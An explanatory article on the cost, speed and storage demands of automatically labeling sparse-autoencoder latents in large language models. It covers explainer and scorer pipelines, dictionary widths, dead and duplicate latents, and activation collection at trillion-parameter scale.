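# The cost and speed of automated interpretability for large models and large feature dictionaries

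## How models label the parts of other models, and where the money goes

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to explain the internal parts of another language model in short, plain-text descriptions. It is a branch of interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internals as well as its answers. Researchers long did this by hand, reading the texts on which one part of a network responded strongly and guessing at the pattern. OpenAI researchers published an automated version in 2023, and the company pointed out that manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI eventually aimed to catch safety problems in its largest models before and after release, but it acknowledged that the technique was far from exposing something like dishonesty.

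Every step of automated labeling costs money, and the number of parts to label in a single model has grown from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. Whether labeling can keep up is therefore largely a question of arithmetic, which requires defining a few terms.

### Neurons and latents

The subject model is the model being studied. It reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a neuron as a unit that takes in the outputs of other units and produces one value. Here, "neuron" means a hidden unit in one of the subject model's MLP layers, the feed-forward blocks between its attention layers.

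Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because most concepts are absent from most text.

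They also tried to train models without superposition, but gave up because a neuron that responds to more than one thing can give a lower loss, so training favors it. In a toy case, one neuron must help distinguish four equally likely situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7.

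A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing after the fact. Researchers train it to rewrite each list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, a particular pattern across the list of activations. Each f(x) is a number, zero or positive, that sets how much of that pattern to add, and b is a constant offset. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and each entry is called a latent or, in many papers, a "feature". Training minimizes the squared error of the sum plus a penalty on the f values, and the penalty pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.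 The sums missed up to 35% of the variance in the activations, and labels for the latents cannot describe that missing part.

In the largest of these dictionaries, for example, the excerpts on which latent number 31,164,353 fires most strongly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Its explanation, the short text that says what a unit responds to, is "Descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers checked this explanation by having Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 firings from 0 (the latent is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strong firings fitted the explanation well, but the weak ones included text about similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers set the latent to ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

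They had picked this latent because it is easy to interpret. The public website Neuronpedia has a weaker example, latent 5900 in a dictionary for Google's small Gemma-2-2B model. GPT-4o-mini labeled it "instances of text related to descriptions or explanations", and it is hard to say what text that label excludes.

### The pipeline in outline

Most labels of this kind come from the same sequence of steps. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these steps with a latent related to going back.

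To collect activations, the researchers first ran a sample of 10 million tokens, mostly web text, through the subject model and its SAE, and recorded which latents fired, where and how strongly. A latent's firing frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active, is usually tiny. In this work, activating excerpts made up less than one in 10,000 of the relevant excerpts. The pipeline then picks excerpts for each latent from this record. The simplest choice is the excerpts on which the latent fires most strongly, but a sample can also include weaker ones. For the latent in question, the excerpts included "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "a return of responsibility".

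Next, a language model called the explainer receives the excerpts, with the firing tokens marked, and writes a one-sentence explanation. Here the explainer was Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It wrote that the latent responds to "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often a return or reversal. A scorer, which may be the same language model with different instructions, then receives this explanation and new excerpts, and predicts which of them make the latent fire. If the explanation is good, the scorer should predict that the latent fires on a text about a retreat but not on one about frozen pizzas.

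Papers from 2026 use the same basic structure. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini for both roles. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the explainer ten excerpts per latent, the five strongest and five random ones. It includes the random ones because the strongest tend to resemble one another and pull the explanation toward their literal wording. It also gives the explainer the output tokens that the latent makes more or less likely.

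### From GPT-2's neurons to open pipelines

The procedure dates from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older OpenAI model. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting, from the explanation alone, its activation on every token of a test text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A more demanding test put the predicted activations back into GPT-2 and measured how much its output changed, but this was too expensive for routine use.

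OpenAI acknowledged that the results were poor. Slightly over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored 0.8 or better, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores dropped sharply as the subject model got larger. Huang and colleagues tested the same explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) and found high error rates even among those in which GPT-4 was most confident.

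In one experiment, Bills and colleagues searched a layer for directions that were easy to explain, rather than using its individual neurons, and the average score in that layer rose from 0.147 to 0.718. SAEs supply such directions in large numbers. By September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues were applying OpenAI's scoring method to SAE latents in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A month later, Bricken and colleagues did much the same with Claude 2, which was given up to 49 examples per latent and then predicted activations on 60 others.

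Earlier labeling projects came mostly from a few well-equipped teams. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that works in the open, released code that let others label latents with open-weight models, and this became the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. It cut costs mainly in scoring. The scorer gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a label fits a whole excerpt, or whether the right tokens in it are marked, instead of predicting a number for every token.

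### What the bill consists of

For a dictionary that already exists, the cost of labeling comes to:

**total cost = (tokens read × cost of running the subject model per token) + storage + number of units × (cost of explaining one + cost of scoring one)**

Larger subject models cost more to run, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters they use on each token. The SAE must also run, and a larger dictionary makes this more expensive because the encoder computes a value for every latent. Storage grows with the corpus and the number of latents active per token if researchers record every firing, but with the size of the dictionary if they keep a fixed number of excerpts per latent.

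The cost of explaining and scoring grows with the size of the dictionary but hardly depends directly on the size of the subject model. An excerpt of 32 tokens is the same length whether it comes from GPT-2 or from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time, usually with weights that only its developer holds). Model size does raise the cost indirectly, because researchers tend to train more and larger dictionaries for larger models, often one or more for every layer. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a release in which Google DeepMind did this for models of up to 27 billion parameters. A single pass over the corpus can serve all the layers at once, but each latent in each layer needs its own explanation. Paulo and colleagues add that explaining a latent by its inputs means approximating the computation that leads up to it, which may become hard when the subject model is very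 capable. A more expensive explainer might then be the only remedy.

Token counts give a rough idea of where the money goes. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through the subject model. Their explainer processed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each latent, or about 168 million tokens for a dictionary of 131,000 latents, not counting instructions. Scoring each explanation on 100 excerpts by the yes-or-no method takes about 17,000 input tokens, or 2.2 billion for the dictionary. About 70% of these scoring tokens repeat from one request to the next, and a provider may charge less for them. In total, the labeling models processed around 240 times as many tokens as the subject model. On these settings, explaining and scoring account for most of the cost unless the subject model costs vastly more per token than the models that label it.

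The size of the corpus matters a great deal, however. With 10 million tokens, 15% of the latents in one such dictionary never fired, which left no examples to show an explainer. Finding examples of rare latents takes more text. *SAE Interprets MoE* used 1.5 billion tokens, 150 times as many, and at that size the cost of running a large subject model is no longer negligible.

The formula excludes SAE training and salaries, and published totals differ in what else they omit. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. This estimate counts only the API calls to the labeling model.

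### Dollars, hours and quality

Labeling could be affordable and still too slow. On a single workstation graphics card, EleutherAI's compressed copy of Llama 3 70B took about three seconds per explanation. At that rate, explaining a million latents one after another would take 36 days, not counting scoring. Because the explanations don't depend on one another, 36 such cards could do the work in a day, using about the same total machine time. Wall-clock time therefore depends mostly on how much hardware someone can get at once. It is harder to reduce when a single explanation takes many steps that must run in sequence.

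Quality is the hardest sense of keeping up to pin down, because a team can always explain every unit by accepting worse explanations. Scores only partly reveal this. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores changed when they varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. With OpenAI's simulation method on a small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Under most of the scoring methods they tried, the ten best-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Averages were more stable. On the same small model, the mean score for yes-or-no detection stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four quite different corpora. An average score may therefore be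 a rough guide to the quality of a whole dictionary, but a single latent's score is a much less reliable guide to that latent.

Even an average score can mislead about how useful the labels are. Bricken and colleagues ran their pipeline on an untrained network with random weights, and its latents got a higher median score than the trained model's. Many of the untrained network's latents each fired on one particular token, which made them easy to describe.

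*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, treats every description of a latent as a hypothesis and grades the support for it. A label has weak support if it rests only on selected excerpts where the latent fires. Support is moderate if the label correctly predicts the latent's behavior on unseen excerpts, both those where it fires and those where it is silent. Stronger support requires testing the label on texts that resemble the described pattern but should leave the latent silent, and checking that the label does not fit similar latents equally well. Each of these tests requires more calls to a scorer for every latent in the dictionary.

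## How many latents there are to label

Every latent needs its own explanation, so the number of latents largely determines the size of the labeling job. Researchers choose this number when they train the dictionaries. They pick a width for each dictionary (the number of latents in it), the layers to cover, and the places to tap within each layer:

**number of latents = width × layers × places tapped per layer**

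Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so one dictionary of 16,384 latents per layer makes 425,984 latents, more than the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides dictionaries of this width at three places in each layer, on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream, which is the running total that every block adds to. That triples the count to about 1.3 million. The release also includes dictionaries four times as wide at all the same places, and a few with up to a million latents at selected layers. In total, the SAEs for this small model have about 10.5 million latents. With the sets for the 9B model and a few layers of the 27B model, the release has more than 30 million.

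That total counts only one version of each dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues published several versions, which differ in how many latents are active on an average token, and the full release contains over 2,000 dictionaries. Nobody needs labels for every version, but the latents differ between versions, so a team has to choose one before paying for explanations.

The successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025, is much larger. It has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents at the same three places on every layer of the Gemma 3 models. The largest of these models has 62 layers, so one dictionary of each width at each place on every layer makes 52 million latents. There are two sparsity settings and a second set of dictionaries for the chat-tuned version, which bring the total to 207 million latents for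 a model with only 27 billion parameters.

OpenAI and Anthropic instead trained very wide dictionaries on a single layer. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. At the other extreme, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses dictionaries small enough to compare latent by latent.

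| Date | Source | Subject model | Latents per dictionary | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 | One layer |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 131,072, among other sizes | One layer |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | One layer |
| August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | Every layer of the two smaller models; over 30 million latents |
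| February 2025 | *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* | GPT-2 small | 768 and 1,536 | One layer |
| December 2025 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | About 16,000 to 1 million | Every layer; about 157 million latents at one sparsity setting, before chat versions and extras |

Neuronpedia hosts many other public sets, including Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen Scope, and newer dictionaries for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. In 2026 its search covers 50 million latents and other vectors, about a third of the number of Gemma Scope 2 latents in the table.

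### Why dictionaries get wider

A wider dictionary reconstructs the activations more accurately, but the gains come slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries that predicts the error from the number of latents, n, and the number active on each token. They scaled the error so that 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation. With 32 latents active per token, the formula works out to roughly:

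error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

Each doubling of n cuts the second term by about 11%, and halving it takes some 70 times as many latents. Adding latents does not lower the first term, which sets a minimum error. The researchers had not expected to find this minimum, and suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise. At 16 million latents the formula gives an error of 0.30. Extrapolated far beyond the dictionaries they trained, it gives 0.25 at a billion latents and 0.22 at a trillion, so the curve does not show a number of latents at which a dictionary is complete.

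Other measurements also show error falling slowly as latents are added. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exponents between 0.12 and 0.18 for SAEs trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize whole texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubling the number of latents from 768 to 1,536 on GPT-2 small lowers the squared error by 18%, partly because slightly more latents are active per token. Doubling it from 16,384 to 32,768 on Gemma-2-2B lowers the error by only 8%.

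Teams widen their dictionaries anyway, partly because that is an efficient use of additional compute. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so a team with a fixed budget can increase one only by reducing the other. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the best values of both grow as power laws in compute, and the number of latents grows somewhat faster. If this trend holds, a team with 100 times the compute should train a dictionary with more than 10 times as many latents. The researchers warn that the trend may change at larger budgets.

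Gao and colleagues doubt that this is the right way to choose a width. Minimizing error makes sense for language models because developers care about their predictions, but people train SAEs to get the latents. Wider dictionaries also reach a low error more easily, which makes comparing widths unfair. They therefore trained other dictionaries until the error stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as n^0.65 for a dictionary of n latents, so a dictionary 10 times as wide needed about 4.5 times the tokens and 45 times the compute.

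Within a family of models built like GPT-4, larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error at a fixed number of active latents, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a dictionary contains a particular concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested for individual concepts by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that named one, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model explained what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the paper found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in its 34-million-latent dictionary.

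Differences in how often concepts occurred explained much of why some lacked a latent. The researchers took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods) and counted how often each appeared in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Common names usually had a latent and rare ones usually did not, with a similar cutoff in all four categories. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when it occurred slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of latents in the dictionary that actually fire. For the largest dictionary, N was about 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion such latents to have an even chance of getting its own.

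This is a long extrapolation from three dictionaries on one layer of one model. The concepts were single words with few other meanings, and the researchers counted them by matching text, so some uses of "lead" went into the total for the metal. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Sonnet's, so the experiment cannot show whether a concept lacked a latent because it was rare in the SAEs' training text or because it was rare in Sonnet's. But the general direction fits the results of Lieberum and colleagues, who widened dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B from 16,384 latents to 524,288 and found that most latents in the wider dictionaries fired less often.

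Under this rule, if an SAE must see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents, and compute has to grow with the square of that number. A dictionary 100 times as wide would then take 10,000 times the compute. The trend that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4 implies an increase closer to 2,000 times, but they point out that the trend must eventually break down, because the amount of text per latent would shrink toward zero.

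### Estimates of a complete dictionary

The highest published figure is in OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which says that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take "billions or trillions" of latents. The page gives no derivation, but it reports that 16 million latents were not enough. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from an SAE of that size, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

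The same dictionary looks almost complete by a more common measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero. By that measure, the SAE preserves 98.2% of performance. Gao and colleagues consider this misleading because zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does better. The tenth-of-the-compute figure seems more informative, though it measures lost performance and cannot be converted into a number of missing latents.

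Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives no total for the number of latents in a model. The researchers write that they had probably found orders of magnitude too few even in the one layer they studied, and that they would not know how to tell if they had found them all. They think finding every latent in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model did. They call this untenable and ask for more efficient algorithms. For comparison, the first Gemma Scope release, which did not claim to be complete, used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3.

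In the first version of their paper, Paulo and colleagues estimated that explaining Gemma Scope would take tens of millions of explanations, and that the number for Llama models of 70 to 405 billion parameters "could easily reach hundreds of millions, if not billions". These estimates are for dictionaries of the kind that researchers already train, whether or not those dictionaries capture every concept.

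Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so training a dictionary of about a million latents at each of three places per layer would produce 252 million latents. The 405B model has 126 layers, and a dictionary as wide as Anthropic's largest at just one place per layer would produce 4.2 billion. Gemma Scope 2 already has more than 200 million latents for a model well under half the size of Llama 3.1 70B, counting every version of its dictionaries.

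### Dead, split and duplicate latents

These figures count dictionary entries, which often don't correspond to distinct concepts. Some entries are dead, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* defines as not activating over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest Claude dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million working latents out of 34 million.

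Better training largely prevents latents from dying. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, but only 7% in their GPT-4 dictionary. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. As a result, OpenAI's dictionary has more working latents than Anthropic's, despite being half as wide.

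Dead latents also cost nothing to explain, but they are hard to tell apart from latents that fire rarely. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of latents never fired on web text cut into passages of 256 tokens. This fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs. With short passages from a corpus closer to the training data, it was 1%.

The usual test for dead latents, which checks whether a latent fires in a sample of 10 million tokens, would fail at much larger widths. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of firing in that sample, so the test would misclassify nearly all such latents as dead.

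Splitting also inflates the count. One San Francisco latent in Anthropic's smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. Lieberum and colleagues think the sparsity penalty may encourage this. If two concepts often appear together, an SAE can activate one latent for the combination instead of one for each, which incurs a smaller penalty. Some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary would then represent combinations of concepts it could already express.

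Larger dictionaries also add some new features. The two larger Claude dictionaries, for example, contain a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. Splitting can be useful too, since eleven San Francisco latents may distinguish things that a single latent cannot. But each of the eleven needs an explanation precise enough to separate it from its neighbors, which is harder than writing "San Francisco" once.

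In a related problem called absorption, a general latent fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe this as a specialized latent taking over a broader property. For instance, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge might also encode that the text is about a bridge, so a general bridge latent doesn't activate there. The label "bridges" would then be slightly wrong for the general latent. In the same survey, they note that some studies check whether latents recur when researchers retrain a dictionary from scratch, but they caution that a latent can recur without its label being right.

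Latents also repeat across layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what was there, so the same information is often present at many depths. Paulo and colleagues found that dictionaries on nearby layers are highly similar. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build multi-layer dictionaries by combining latents from single-layer ones, they at first kept selecting latents for roughly the same concept. They fixed this by starting from the earliest layer and, for each latent they chose, excluding its closest matches in later layers.

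One of the resulting designs, the crosscoder, is a single dictionary trained on four layers at once. The widest has about a million latents, whereas four separate dictionaries of that width would have four million in total. The number of latents therefore need not grow in proportion to the number of layers. But the designers chose the width in advance, so the smaller total doesn't show that three-quarters of the separate latents would be duplicates.

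### How much is left of "billions"

Duplicates inflate the estimate of Paulo and colleagues the most. Covering the 405B Llama model with very wide dictionaries would take 4.2 billion latents. If every layer repeated the one before, only 34 million of these would be distinct, and if the share of dead latents matched that in Anthropic's largest dictionary, only 12 million would need labels. Layers do differ, so the true figure must be higher, but nobody has measured how much higher. A count in the billions for a large open-weight model is best read as the number of labels needed to cover every entry without first checking for duplicates.

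The estimate from concept frequency holds up better. It already counts only working latents on a single layer, so excluding dead latents and duplicates across layers does not reduce it. Accounting for splitting does not reduce it either, because the dictionaries behind the rule already contained many split latents. A billion working latents is still a reasonable extrapolation of how many the 2024 methods would need to find once-in-a-billion concepts, though they would represent far fewer than a billion distinct concepts.

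A dictionary like that may not be necessary. A dictionary can represent a concept without having a separate latent for it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Width on its own is also a poor goal. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent at a time, by having a latent for every possible direction, but would reveal no structure.

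A frequency cutoff would be a more sensible target than a total number of latents. By Anthropic's rule, a dictionary with about a million working latents should have a better-than-even chance of containing any given concept that occurs once per million tokens. Rarer concepts that matter, such as those in a dangerous technical field, may not require a dictionary a thousand times larger. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that specialized sampling of the training data improves access to rare concepts. If a concept is a thousand times more common in a specialist corpus than on the web, then by the same rule a dictionary trained on that corpus could be a thousand times smaller and still have a latent for it.

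## Collecting activations and finding example texts

Published prices per explanation usually leave out the cost of collecting activations, the step that finds example texts for each latent. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, for example, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) put the cost of describing one neuron of Llama 3.1 8B at about 4.6 cents. That figure covers the explainer's fees and the GPU (graphics processor) time for scoring, but not the time spent running Llama on the texts.

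The omission hardly matters for a short corpus, but the missing cost grows quickly as dictionaries get wider.

### From text to latents

Collecting activations only requires the subject model to process existing text, which takes much less GPU time than generating it. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in February 2026, distinguishes two modes of running a language model. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of an existing text together, so the GPUs can do many calculations in parallel. In decode, it generates tokens one at a time, and the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Activation collection needs only prefill, even if the text is the model's own output, because a team can generate the answers first and then run the finished transcripts back through the model to record the activations.

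At each layer of interest, the run produces a list of activations for every token, and the SAE's encoder converts this list into latent values. For each latent, the encoder multiplies the activations by that latent's row of weights, adds an offset, and sets the result to zero if it falls below a threshold. In Paulo and colleagues' work, fewer than 60 latents per token had values above zero.

Encoding takes little compute for one modest dictionary but a lot for a full set. A network needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token, so the encoder of a 131,072-latent dictionary has about 470 million weights, or 5% as many as the model. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of this width at three places in each of the 42 layers. Together, the 126 encoders have around 60 billion weights, more than six times as many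 as the model, so they account for most of the arithmetic when all of them are run.

The team then chooses which excerpts to keep for each latent. Choi and colleagues kept those with the highest peak activation. They made separate lists for the most positive and most negative values, because the neurons they studied can have negative activations. They noticed that a behavior they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations, which these lists miss.

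Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing example texts for the explainer. Choosing the texts with the strongest activations led to concise, specific explanations that often failed to cover weaker activations. Random sampling from all activations led to broader explanations, which sometimes fit the strongest examples less well. Stratified sampling, which divides the activations into ten bands by strength and draws from each band, sometimes led to explanations too broad to be meaningful.

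Scoring needs its own examples, so Choi and colleagues split their corpus into three equal parts: one for writing candidate descriptions, one for choosing the best, and one for a final test. Each part must contain enough examples on its own, so this design takes three times as much text.

### What to keep on disk

A team can save the raw activations, only the nonzero latents, or only a short list of excerpts for each latent, and these options require vastly different amounts of storage.

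Raw activations take the most space. Lieberum and colleagues stored every number in 32 bits, or about 14 kB per token for one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They found that running the model and the SAEs in a 16-bit format made a negligible difference to the results, so storing activations in 16 bits, which takes half the space, would probably be enough for labeling.

EleutherAI's delphi library, the maintained version of the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues used, saves only the nonzero latents. Its documentation recommends using at least 10 million tokens of text, and the example splits them into passages of 256 tokens. Delphi saves the activation and location of each firing, along with the tokens. If a record stores the passage, position, latent number and activation in four bytes each, one firing takes 16 bytes, and a token with 60 firings takes just under 1 kB.

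Delphi splits these files by latent number, so a job that labels part of the dictionary can load only the files it needs. One component then extracts excerpts from the saved text, and another divides them between the explainer and the scorer. The files contain every activation, so a team can change its sampling method later without running the subject model again. Delphi can also use a small embedding model to find excerpts that are similar in meaning to the activating ones but do not activate the latent, which makes the test harder.

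A running list takes the least space on a long corpus. The program keeps, say, 40 excerpts per latent and replaces the weakest whenever it finds a stronger one. With 32 tokens per excerpt and eight bytes per token (four for the token and four for its activation), this takes about 10 kB per latent, however long the corpus is. A random sample works similarly. Once the list is full, the program gives the nth firing a 40/n chance of replacing a random entry, so every firing is equally likely to be on the final list. For a stratified sample, a team could keep a larger random list and sort it by strength at the end.

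For one dictionary of 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, these methods take roughly the following space:

| What the team keeps | Space per token | 10 million tokens | 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, 32-bit | 14 kB | 143 GB | 43 TB |
| Nonzero latents, 60 per token | 1 kB | 10 GB | 2.9 TB |
| 40 excerpts per latent | None once the lists are full | 1.3 GB | 1.3 GB |

Storing only the nonzero latents saves less space when more of them fire. At 300 active latents per token, the upper limit for the Claude dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, each token's record takes 4.8 kB.

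Raw activations are worth storing when a team wants to train several SAEs on them, since they do not depend on any particular dictionary. For most of Gemma Scope's dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues saved activations for 8 billion tokens, which took about 110 TB for each place in each layer of the 9B model. The whole project took about 22 PB (petabytes, or thousands of terabytes). They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Training a single SAE at full speed required reading more than a gigabyte per second from disk, so the researchers built a server that let several training jobs share the same data. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 PB, five times as much, and trained over a trillion SAE parameters.

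The first Gemma Scope used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind (2024). By a rough count of operations, running the three Gemma 2 models over the text took around 1% of Gemma Scope's compute, and training the SAEs took nearly all the rest.

A team labeling a finished dictionary needs each activation only once, so it can encode the activation immediately and discard it. EleutherAI's training library stores no activations even during training, according to its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, so it must recompute them whenever someone tries new settings. A team that still has the raw activations from training can instead pass them through the finished SAE and find example texts without running the subject model again, as long as it has kept track of which token each activation came from.

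### Three billion tokens through Kimi K2

Goodfire recorded activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, over 3 billion tokens. It did this to train an SAE, but labeling features would need the same kind of run.

Speed was the main obstacle. At 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as an example of a naive setup, 3 billion tokens would take nearly a year. The company instead modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, which is a program that runs large models efficiently for many requests at once. One node (a machine with eight GPUs) then processed 14,000 tokens per second while recording, and ten nodes finished the job in six hours:

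3,000,000,000 tokens ÷ (10 × 14,000 tokens per second) ≈ 21,400 seconds ≈ 6 hours

10 nodes × 8 GPUs × 6 hours = 480 GPU-hours

A less optimized method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

Goodfire doesn't say which type of GPU it used or what it paid. In October 2024, Choi and colleagues paid $5,174 for 2,891 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs, or about $1.79 an hour. At that rate, 480 GPU-hours would cost about $860. A model of this size probably calls for newer GPUs with more memory, which cost more to rent. At three times the price, the run would cost about $2,600. Both estimates come to less than a dollar per million tokens, so the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used would cost between $3 and $9, even with a trillion-parameter subject model.

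The engineering was harder, because the methods that make an inference server fast also obscure which document and position each activation came from. To keep the GPUs busy, the server joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long batch. It also cuts long texts into chunks and processes them in separate passes. Knowing the source matters more for labeling than for training an SAE, because researchers shuffle the activations before training anyway, while an explainer has to see the text around each firing.

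Kimi K2 is also too large for one GPU, so the server divides every layer among eight. Each GPU has only part of the result until they combine their outputs. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after the GPUs merged the output of the MLP block, when each GPU had the complete result. Recording earlier would have given eight fragments, and recording at this point on every GPU would have given eight identical copies. Goodfire also did not support a feature that replays prerecorded sequences of GPU operations, since it mainly speeds up text generation.

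Finally, the GPUs must not sit idle while the activations are being saved to disk. The modified server copies the activations to a spare buffer in GPU memory, which is quick, and moves on to the next batch. A separate process transfers them to the computer's main memory, and another regroups them by document, adds each token's position, compresses the result and writes it to disk.

The activations for the 3 billion tokens took about 33 TB after compression, or 11 kB per token. That is less than the 14 kB for Gemma 2 9B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 numbers per token, which would take about 14 kB uncompressed in a 16-bit format. That is only twice the width of Gemma's, so storage per layer grows much more slowly than parameter count.

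Recording activations at one place in each of Kimi K2's roughly 60 layers would bring the total to about 2 PB. A single pass could record them all, but each node would have to write about 9 GB per second instead of 150 MB. Encoding the activations as the model produces them would avoid writing this much data, but the encoders would need GPU time. A million-latent encoder for every layer would require about 450 billion weights in total, 14 times the 32 billion parameters that Kimi K2 uses on each token.

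### How much text a rare latent takes

For a latent with firing frequency p, a corpus of T tokens contains about T × p firings. Seeing k of them therefore takes, on average:

**tokens needed = k ÷ p**

With 40 examples per latent, Goodfire's speed on ten nodes, and the 2024 price of $1.79 per GPU-hour, the rule gives these figures for running the subject model:

| Firing frequency | Tokens for 40 firings | Time | Cost |
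|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 4 million | 29 seconds | $1 |
| One in a million | 40 million | 5 minutes | $11 |
| One in 10 million | 400 million | 48 minutes | $110 |
| One in 100 million | 4 billion | 8 hours | $1,100 |
| One in a billion | 40 billion | 79 hours | $11,000 |

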